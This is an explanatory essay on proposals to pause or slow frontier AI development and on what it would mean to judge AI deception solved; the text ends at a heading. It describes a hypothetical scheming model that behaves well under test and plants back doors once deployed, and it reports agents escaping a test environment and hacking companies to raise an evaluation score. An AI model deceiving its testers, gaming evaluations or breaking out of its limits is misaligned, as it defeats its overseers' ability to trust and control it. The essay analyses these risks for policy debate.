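# Pausing or slowing AI development: whether it can work, and what happens if deception is judged solved first

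## What a pause is, and what it would mean to solve deception

An AI pause is a halt to training or developing more capable frontier models, the models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. It may last for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. A slowdown, which its supporters often call pacing, deliberately slows frontier development without stopping it. In 2023, campaigners and academic researchers made the early demands for a pause. By late 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two companies that build frontier models, had also begun asking for limits on their industry, though not the ones the campaigners wanted.

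People who want delay worry about cyberattacks, biological weapons, lost jobs and the loss of human control. Many also doubt that anyone can yet reliably align an AI system, meaning make it pursue what its developers and users intend. One reason for their doubt is that developers judge a model largely by watching what it does, and a capable enough model might behave well because someone is watching. If that can happen, good test results are weaker evidence than they appear, which makes extra time to find better checks more valuable.

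### Four ways in which proposals differ

People use the word "pause" for plans that have little in common. In 2023, forecasters and activists who all thought AI was dangerous debated pausing it, but they could not agree on what the word meant, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*.

Part of the confusion about pauses comes from treating halting and slowing as the same thing. *Deconfusing pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates a long-term global moratorium from measures that only buy time. A moratorium needs agreement between the great powers and strict enforcement, and it has to keep working as the technology changes. Slowing can come from ordinary safety regulation or rising costs, and one leading state can begin it alone. The post recommends dropping the word "pause" because using it for both makes slowing look harder than it is and a moratorium look easier.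 Regulation can still stop development without ordering a halt, if it demands proof of safety that no company can supply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours slowing rather than halting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

Proposals also differ in who has to stop. A single company can pause immediately, but its rivals would carry on. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, partly because they estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Anthropic has also said that a real pause would require major developers in several countries to stop together, under rules that everyone could verify, according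 to an AFP report carried by the Nigerian broadcaster Channels TV.

How long the delay lasts is a separate choice. The best-known request, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked for at least six months. The institute, a think tank that campaigns on risks from AI, later backed the Statement on Superintelligence, which sets no end date. It calls for a prohibition on AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Hardin (2026) collected his remarks in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

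A fixed-term pause can run out with nothing learned, and Astral Codex Ten adds that hardware keeps improving in the meantime, so progress might jump when work resumes. An open-ended halt avoids the arbitrary date but needs a relaxation condition, a term in the agreement that loosens or ends the limits once it is met. Somebody has to decide when the condition is met, so an open-ended halt, unlike a six-month pause, can end because people believe deception has been solved.

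Proposals also differ on when a pause should begin. The 2023 letter called for an immediate one. Several participants in that year's debate preferred what Astral Codex Ten calls a surgical pause, in which development continues until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stops for as long as the leader's advantage allows. A country two years ahead could stop for slightly under two years. This plan requires somebody to know both where the danger begins and how large the lead is. The reason for waiting is that alignment researchers learn more from advanced models. Amodei similarly argues that a six-month pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were not capable of significant deception, so researchers would have had little of it to study in those six months.

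In a statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed tying the decision to successive capability thresholds. Developers would pass each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Such a plan would halt development only if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, which may never happen.

### Which stage of development stops

A frontier model is developed in stages, and a proposed pause can stop one while the others continue. In the first stage, pretraining, the model acquires its basic capabilities from a very large body of data. Pretraining uses large amounts of compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes it as the most expensive and time-consuming part of the work. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks such as repairing software,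 a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. The company's staff then use the model internally, often to help build its successor, before the company releases it to customers.

The pause proposed in the 2023 letter applied to training. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said that other research would continue and existing products would stay on the market. It suggested the amount of computation used in a training run as a workable measure of how powerful the resulting model would be. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same compute. When Anthropic announced a delay in November 2026, it postponed the pretraining of its next model, while smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News.

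A waiting period instead restricts how a company uses a new model internally. Amodei has suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve later ones. Holding a finished model back from customers is a different measure, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count as pacing because capability keeps growing inside the company.

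The choice of stage can matter more than the length of the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate the effects of different delays. In the model, a single six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly low. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every model improvement, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both figures are medians from one group's model, and Lifland stresses the wide uncertainty around the second. Still, the gap is large enough that "Anthropic paused for six weeks" poorly describes how much time anyone gained.

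A check for deception just before release comes late if the company's engineers have already given the model access to their code and computers.

### Deception risk

Deception risk, which researchers also call scheming, is the risk that a model hides its aims and behaves well in tests so it can pursue those aims later. An "aim" here can simply be a result that the model's behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not the model has an inner life.

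Suppose a company trains a model to write software, and training leaves it with an aim nobody intended, such as keeping copies of itself running. The company tests whether the model plants back doors (hidden ways into a system) in its code. The model recognises the test and works out that the company would retrain it after finding a back door, so it writes clean code. Reassured, the company puts the model in charge of real servers, where it plants a back door. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness, and it makes the clean code weak evidence of how the model will behave outside the test.

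By contrast, a model that leaves a security hole by mistake, because it misunderstood the program, will tend to do so whether or not anyone is testing it. More testing will therefore tend to find the hole.

In misuse, the aim comes from the people using the model rather than from the model itself. The Future of Life Institute cites a case from OpenAI's documentation in which GPT-4 could be prompted to trick a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, into completing a Captcha, a test meant to keep machines out. Because people prompted the deception, the case is evidence that a model could carry out a trick, but not that it had a hidden purpose of its own.

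A model can also pursue the wrong goal without pretending to behave well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents (models that act on computers with little supervision) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. By this account, the agents pursued the wrong goal and went to alarming lengths for it, but nothing in it shows them behaving well in a test to win more freedom afterwards.

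These distinctions affect which kind of delay people want. Someone worried mainly about errors or misuse can accept licensing, in which a regulator examines each new model before it goes further. But licensing depends on the examination working, and Astral Codex Ten observes that people who expect an AI to be able to fool the regulator have reason to reject licensing and ask for a total stop.

### What "solved" could mean

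When an official or a company says that deception is solved, the claim could be any of three, and they differ enormously in strength.

The weakest is that testers have looked for deception in today's models and found none. There may be none, but the models may also hide it well, or the testers may have looked in the wrong places. This problem came up early in the 2023 debate. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, took developers' success in making language models behave as a sign that alignment was going well. Others replied that the same training might produce models that say pleasant things to the people with power over them while keeping different goals. Astral Codex Ten records that they never settled the disagreement, and good behaviour alone could not have settled it, because both sides expected the models to behave well.

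A stronger claim is that a method for detecting deception works on today's models. Researchers could test this by training a model to conceal an aim, then giving it to colleagues who don't know what the aim is. If the colleagues' technique repeatedly exposes the aim and raises few false alarms on ordinary models, they have a tool with a measured success rate, which is better evidence than an absence of findings. That rate applies only to the kind of concealment trained into the models, and to models about as capable as those tested.

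The claim that would matter most for superintelligence is that a method is known to work on models much stronger than any that exist. Nobody can check this directly, so anyone making the claim needs a reason to expect that success on current models will carry over to stronger ones. Scher and colleagues instead expect far harder alignment problems to appear only at capability levels where humanity could not recover from a failure. Their paper offers intuitions for this prediction rather than a full defence. Some support comes from a less likely source, OpenAI, which says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. This is a reason to be careful about extrapolating from present success, although OpenAI gives no measurements.

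People disagree about how long it would take to gain the strongest kind of knowledge. Lifland wants dangerous systems held back until people know "with high confidence" how to build them safely, and he does not believe that this is only a year or two away for superintelligence. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Strictly speaking, the two views are compatible, because that work could greatly reduce the risk without solving the problem.

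"Judged solved" means that decision makers no longer treat deception as a reason for delay, whether or not they are correct. They could be wrong because the method missed something in the models it was supposed to clear, or they could be right about only some systems. For example, a laboratory might truthfully report that its method catches every planted deception in its current model, and a minister might conclude that the next two generations of models need no delay. The laboratory has made no error, but the minister may have made one by applying the result to models nobody has built yet.

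These cases may be hard to tell apart when the decision is made, because a scheming model that recognises the test passes it just as an honest model does. Officials can also make the opposite mistake and keep treating deception as unsolved after researchers have solved it. People would then miss out on whatever good the delayed systems would have done.

### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute calls on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs do not act quickly. No pause follows.
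- September 2023: the debate on pausing opens on the Effective Altruism Forum; its organiser, in the announcement *Debate series*, already thinks the letter unlikely to succeed but credits it with drawing attention to slowing AI.
- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute launches the Statement on Superintelligence.
- November 2025: Scher and colleagues publish a draft treaty for a halt that could last decades.
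- 4 June 2026: Anthropic writes that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as reported in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.
- The same week: President Trump signs an order giving the US government 30 days to review the most powerful American models before release, Channels TV reports.
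- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses the escape of its agents; Sam Altman, its chief executive, says that the breach forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios.
- 28 July 2026: more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies ask the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI if that becomes necessary, reports Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
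- September 2026: Amodei calls for pacing; Altman and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, agree, and Trump rejects a slowdown, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.
- September 2026: OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, as OpenAI confirms two months later.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic puts off pretraining its next model until at least January, reports Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*; on the same day Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and OpenAI proposes its capability thresholds.
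- 1 December 2026: Lifland replies that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China.

Deception is only one of the reasons people have asked for these measures. OpenAI warns that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding, and the Statement on Superintelligence demands public support, which no laboratory result could supply. But the fear that a model might fool its examiners is a large part of the case, particularly for those who want a halt rather than a regulator. If people want a delay partly because deception is unsolved, what happens to the delay once officials believe it has been solved?

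## The case for halting frontier development until it is shown to be safe

What happens if deception is judged solved first depends partly on how much of the case for a halt rests on deception. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI alignment for over two decades, makes the most demanding version of the case. In 2024 MIRI said it was putting policy, communications and governance research ahead of technical alignment work, and aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. Scher and his co-authors wrote their draft treaty at MIRI.

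### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Developers may build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody knows a method that would reliably align it.
3. If a misaligned superintelligence took control, people could not take control back.
4. Learning how to align it will take longer than a race between companies and countries allows.

Anyone who accepts all four claims has a reason to stop development before superintelligence arrives and to keep it stopped until somebody finds a reliable method.

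The worry about timing rests largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Scher and colleagues (2025) cite independent experts whose median forecasts for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Substantially superhuman systems might follow within months or a few years. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan, prompted by fears of similar speed, to spread development over perhaps a decade, "as opposed to just a single year". The plan calls for a verified slowdown, so a person can believe superintelligence is close without concluding that all development should stop.

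Nobody can check forecasts of superintelligence in advance, but the case for a halt only requires that it be possible soon. Scher and colleagues treat the uncertainty as a reason to stop early. A surgical pause, timed to start just before dangerous capabilities appear, would require a reliable forecast of which training run will produce them, and researchers can't make one. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to police its use as well as any further training.

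The claim that nobody can align such a system starts from how developers make models. They shape a model's behaviour with an automated process rather than writing it line by line. The process adjusts the model's weights, which are hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, until its outputs score well. Afterwards nobody can say with certainty why the model made a particular choice, or edit the weights to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues add that developers have failed at much easier problems. Users can still get models to produce what their developers forbid, and models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks.

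This is decent evidence that present training methods leave defects, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence would turn on people, which is a much larger defect than cheating on a programming task. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but denies that Yudkowsky's argument supports a probability above 98 per cent.

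Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive most dangers from AI, including economic upheaval and new biological weapons. They worry more about a misaligned superintelligence because it could take control permanently. It might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't include human survival.

The people best placed to gain time by slowing down are competing with one another. Axios reported in July 2026 that America's AI developers increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Alignment research might go faster if AI systems did much of it, and Anthropic has made this a focus of its work. Scher and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that a system too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve alignment, while a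 stronger one would already have to be trustworthy, or at least controllable. Deception matters a good deal here, because people would be relying on research that the model might be sabotaging.

Advocates of a halt argue from very different levels of risk. MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. Scher and colleagues argue from a much lower figure, 10 per cent, which they consider unacceptable because the nuclear industry and other fields take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey connected with top AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These figures are opinions, and nobody has a measured failure rate to use instead.

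Although the lower estimate is easier to believe, it makes a halt harder to justify. Almost any halt is worth having if extinction is nearly certain, but if the chance is one in ten, it matters how much of that risk less drastic measures could remove and what new risks the halt would bring. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7 per cent, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. That would still be far too high by the standard Scher and colleagues apply.

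### Why the first serious failure may come too late

People usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. When an aeroplane crashes, investigators find the part that cracked, and the next aeroplane has a better one. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* compares some optimists about alignment to someone who is sure they can build a safe aircraft on the first try. If anything, the comparison understates the danger, because investigators would still be alive to study a failed aircraft, while a failure of advanced AI might leave no one to learn from it.

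Weaker models may not have the accidents that would warn people about stronger ones, partly because the dangerous behaviour requires an opportunity that weaker models lack. If a model is too weak to seize control, researchers can't learn from watching it whether a model that could seize control would do so. Reed, summarising an interview with a researcher, writes that experiments on frontier models can only approximate superintelligence "from below". Deception makes the problem worse, since a scheming model has a strong reason to avoid visible failures until people can no longer respond.

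With recursive self-improvement, developers might go from a model too weak to do lasting damage to one too strong to stop in only a few months. Even a clear warning could then leave too little time to act.

The events of July 2026 count somewhat against a halt. People discovered that OpenAI's agents had escaped, and the company paused training, so some failures are evidently small enough to study. Supporters of a halt can reply that a repair that works on those agents may not work on a far more capable successor. The disagreement is about whether the hardest alignment problems appear in a smaller form first. If they do, developers can make a lot of progress by trial and error, and a halt could be short or unnecessary. Otherwise, a run of successful repairs could make developers most confident just before a failure they can't repair.

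### The draft agreement of November 2025

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would put the United States and China in charge. They would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and either country could veto changes from the technical body running the agreement day to day. Other states would join to keep their access to AI chips, or under pressure such as sanctions. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, could follow the rules without signing, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues want every country covered because they expect the next developer to catch up within a couple of years if only the two superpowers stop.

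The draft limits training by counting FLOP, the arithmetic operations that a training run uses.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site; developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
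| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover training runs of a size that companies have already carried out. People could keep using existing models. The proposal describes direct limits on capabilities as preferable, but those would require the forecasts that researchers lack.

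These limits depend on controlling chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors in a declared facility, where inspectors could check how its owner used it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the proposal exempts smaller clusters. The council could also cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year.

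The draft treaty would also restrict research, which even arms treaties rarely do. The compute needed to reach a given capability level has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. The draft would therefore control or prohibit research on more efficient training of general-purpose systems, training methods that could evade monitoring, and better AI chips. Researchers could still work on specific applications, such as drug discovery.

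The proposal doesn't assume that governments will sign all this at once. It sketches one possible route, which begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The governments would then exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems and notify each other before large training runs. After testing ways to check compliance, they would impose the full limits and use the time to work on alignment and the social problems advanced AI would cause.

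Introducing a halt slowly also has a drawback. In August 2025, the authors said that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research much just by being run. A later halt would have to deal with more capable models and might require policing how people use them, which the authors expect to be much harder than policing training.

The agreement would have no end date, and the halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues concede that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want the agreement to allow a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment will be.

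### The costs

Scher and colleagues are fairly frank about the drawbacks of their proposal. The world would give up benefits from more capable AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. As a last resort, their draft agreement would also permit military action against AI hardware, including in countries that never joined.

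A halt would give governments powers to track chips and researchers, which an authoritarian could abuse. Advocates of a halt reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave control of it with one to ten people. This is a strong argument against an unregulated race, but a less persuasive one against licensing, which might prevent the same concentration of power with fewer drawbacks. Advocates respond that regulators don't know how to align advanced AI either.

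The benefits lost to a halt may be smaller than they sound, at least at first. The researcher in Reed's summary thinks society could spend years learning to use existing models better even if new training stopped. But those gains would shrink as people learned to use the models well, and they would probably not last through a halt of several decades.

### PauseAI and the Statement on Superintelligence

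PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes a treaty for all members of the United Nations and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would have to approve large training runs and new releases. Developers could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee that the systems were safe. A model would count as more powerful if it had over a trillion parameters, used over 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The compute limit is ten times higher than the one in the Scher draft, but the capability test makes the proposal stricter than that limit suggests, since developers passed GPT-4 long ago. PauseAI wants individual countries, especially the United States, to start immediately, although it doesn't expect any of them to hold back for long while rivals continue.

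The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, is a single sentence that sets no compute limits and proposes no governing council. According to Hardin, it would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". It also requires "strong public buy-in", so scientific agreement alone would not lift the ban. The statement does not specify how broad the consensus must be or who would measure it. This vagueness probably helped it attract signatories as different as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

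The Statement covers only superintelligence, so a company could in principle keep training more capable models below that level. Scher and colleagues would stop much sooner because they don't know where that threshold is.

### If someone says that deception is solved

If a laboratory announced a method that worked on today's models, supporters of a halt would not consider it enough. PauseAI already warns against relying fully on model evaluations. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting the limits, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio, another signatory of the Statement, went further in remarks that Hardin collected, saying that scientists must work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", through misalignment or misuse. No test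 for deception could establish that, because a completely honest system can still do harm.

Some people who don't want a halt also doubt such an announcement. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, told Transformer that a problem can be solvable even if no one has solved it.

However, the demand for a track record fits poorly with the rest of the argument, because the record would come from models weaker than superintelligence, and supporters of a halt distrust that kind of evidence. To satisfy them fully, researchers would need a theory explaining why a method keeps working as systems become stronger. Without one, somebody eventually has to take a risk. Scher and colleagues also suggest that a cautious, globally monitored project should be in place before the limits end, which would reduce that risk but not remove it.

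If the method worked even on superintelligence, much of the case for a halt would weaken. Test results would mean what they appear to mean, people could detect bad aims in weaker models before those models were able to act on them, and they could use AI for alignment research with less fear of sabotage.

Knowing a system's aims would still not enable developers to change them. A company might train one candid model after another and find that each had an unacceptable goal. This would be much better than not knowing, because the company could refuse to use any of them, but a competitor under pressure might be less careful. *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* reports that MIRI's leaders have occasionally said people could well botch alignment even if it proved fairly easy.

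Other reasons for delay do not depend on a model's aims. An obedient superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever commanded it, so PauseAI would require strong democratic control even of safe AI. Scher and colleagues add unemployment and misuse, and think world leaders would probably want at least years to deal with these problems even if researchers solved alignment quickly. The Statement's demand for public support would also still apply if alignment were solved.

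But these reasons support a weaker policy than the Scher draft, whose main motive is misalignment. Dangers that humanity would probably survive may justify some years of delay, or strict licensing, but they seem much less likely to justify decades of restricted research backed by the threat of airstrikes.

### Whether the halt would ever end

A halt with no end date may become permanent if researchers need to study stronger systems to prove them safe, because the halt forbids anyone to build those systems. PauseAI accepts this possibility. It says alignment may be unsolvable, in which case nobody should ever train such systems. People who expect advanced AI to cure diseases would regard a permanent ban as a disaster.

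Scher and colleagues partly address this in their draft agreement, which the Executive Council could revise at any time and would review at a conference every three years. Researchers could keep studying existing models, and the technical body could authorise exceptions for safety evaluations. Leaders who prepare for a long halt can also shorten it later, but people may be unable to undo a superintelligence once it exists.

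The voting rule is a problem for this reply because the United States and China would both have to agree to loosen the limits. The paper presents this as a strength, since it protects the agreement from short-term pressure. But either government could also prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a fear that the other would gain more from resuming.

Scher and colleagues also worry that the agreement might collapse too early. Leaders who suspected a secret project might decide to build superintelligence themselves rather than let someone else get there first. Their draft includes inspections and penalties to prevent this, though they admit they can't predict how well these measures would work.

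## The case for slowing at set points instead of halting

People who would rather slow AI at set points try to settle in advance how each slowdown would end, which advocates of a halt struggle to explain. Developers would keep improving their models up to an agreed level, slow down or stop there, and continue once they had shown they could manage the next stage.

One reason to prefer slowing at set points is that a longer delay would hold back AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, so he takes even a delay of a few years seriously. If delay means more deaths, it makes sense to slow down when doing so would improve safety the most. Supporters of pacing think this is around the point where AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, because progress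 could then be too fast for the people trying to make it safe to keep up. Amodei also expects researchers to use the time well, because he considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes right and wrong when people build AI.

Limits that can rise also give companies a reason to work on safety. Under a halt that might last decades, a laboratory that solves a hard alignment problem may gain nothing from it for years. If solving the problem lets the laboratory train its next model, the laboratory has a commercial motive to put good people on the work, but also to announce that the problem is solved even if it isn't.

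The plan also depends on knowing roughly where the danger begins, which is Scher and colleagues' objection to a surgical pause. Mistakes matter somewhat less with a series of limits than with a single well-timed stop, because regulators who set one limit badly can correct it at the next. But this helps only if no model between the two limits is dangerous enough to prevent the correction.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

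In July 2026, employees of frontier companies signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, a name Amodei gave his own plan about six weeks later. The letter asked the US government for tools to slow AI rather than for an immediate slowdown, so someone could sign it without believing that the time to slow down had come. The request also didn't depend on any finding about deception, because the government could build the tools first and decide later what would justify using them.

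Amodei went further, saying that companies must slow down now. He had become convinced that AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier models, later found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*.

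The escape of OpenAI's agents in July also alarmed him. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, just as misaligned but more capable, could hijack computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this estimate. The July incident did very little economic damage, but that is not very reassuring if only the agents' limited abilities prevented more.

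His September plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They would check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Access to the training process is particularly useful against deception, because a scheming model's test results look fine, but a record of its training might show how it learned to produce them.

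Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei says some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Because laws take time to pass, he wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. In the meantime, Amodei would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

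In November he turned the plan into five principles for American legislation, which UA.News describes in detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would have to report serious incidents publicly.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would examine models for dangers that include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous.
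3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require every frontier company to admit them.
4. **Speed limits on recursive self-improvement.** The law would stop AI systems from building stronger successors without human involvement.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would either limit the compute that companies spend on increasing capabilities, or forbid them to train and deploy models above a given capability level without adequate safeguards.

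Amodei prefers capability levels to compute limits and would let a government agency set the levels. He also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could impose stricter rules, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

A capability level is closer to what people fear than a quantity of compute is, but it is harder to apply before training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it. A regulator needs a good test to enforce a rule against deploying a dangerous model, but enforcing a rule against training one requires a forecast of what the model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues chose compute limits because they did not trust anyone to make that forecast.

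The speed limit avoids some of this difficulty. Under Amodei's version, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve later ones, with narrow exceptions for safety and compliance work. The regulator could extend the wait considerably. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Amodei compares the limit to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

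Suppose a company needs four months to build a successor with its old model's help, but only two with the new model's. If it has to wait three months before using the new model, it can do three quarters of the work with the old one and then finish in about two weeks. The whole job takes three and a half months instead of two. If the new model could instead do the whole job in a week, the same wait would stretch that week to about three months. The wait slows development only a little when AI speeds up research slightly, and a great deal when AI speeds it up enormously, which is when people would most want extra time. This works without anyone predicting which case will arise, but someone still has to decide whether a new model is "significantly" more capable.

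Evidence about deception enters this plan in two ways. The wait ends unless the regulator extends it, so a scheming model that hid well for 90 days would get through. But under the fifth principle, the company must have adequate safeguards before it can go further, and the regulator could interpret "adequate" to require a proven method for detecting deception. Officials who believed that deception was solved could stop extending the waits and approve higher levels without any change in the law.

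Some politicians think this is too permissive. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to the November essay by promoting a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026). Common Dreams still considers Amodei's proposal more detailed and explicit about limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

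### Why Amodei rejects a full pause

Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The third reason rests on Amodei's view that developers' choices affect the chance of an AI disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it and whether they are willing to hold it back. He says good choices can make the risks very small.

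He also thinks Anthropic can get other companies to make good choices, through what he calls a Race to the Top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few of these conversations. He admits that this works best for a leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

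The worry about authoritarian states is a much stronger reason against an American pause that China does not join than against a pause that every relevant country joins and can verify. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, would therefore like Amodei to answer the blogger Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties took part. If Amodei thinks it would still be undesirable, as Mowshowitz suspects, then his argument has to rest on his other two reasons. The benefits of AI are a reason to keep a pause short, but they would hardly justify going ahead if the result were likely to be catastrophic. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether developers can build advanced AI safely.

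Mowshowitz says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes they can, or give any reason to expect that, if safe building became impossible, Amodei "would figure this out and then stop". This gap is serious because a promise to stop only reduces risk if the person making it would notice in time, and an executive whose company and life's work depend on going ahead is poorly placed to notice. Mowshowitz points out elsewhere that Anthropic tells investors, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that the call for pacing does not describe the company's own development or release timelines.

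Roger Dearnaley had already defended Amodei's general position in a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose, he says, that AI has about an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and about 60 per cent if somebody else in the race does. Then Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone, and it is rational for the company to ask everyone to slow down while refusing to go first. The numbers are only illustrations, and a company is likely to overestimate the advantage of its own leadership. More importantly, Dearnaley is replying to people who want Anthropic to stop unilaterally, and he doesn't explain how Amodei would find out if the chance were really 30 per cent instead of 80.

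Amodei's own proposals partly answer this criticism. Embedded evaluators and independent auditors have less reason than an executive to overlook bad news, and they could raise the alarm if the company did not. However, Mowshowitz says the laboratories have not so far given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. Even with full access, outsiders could miss a model that was hiding its aims, which is one of the main ways safe building might prove impossible without anyone noticing. Amodei could answer much of the criticism by naming in advance the test results or failures that would make Anthropic stop.

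### OpenAI's thresholds

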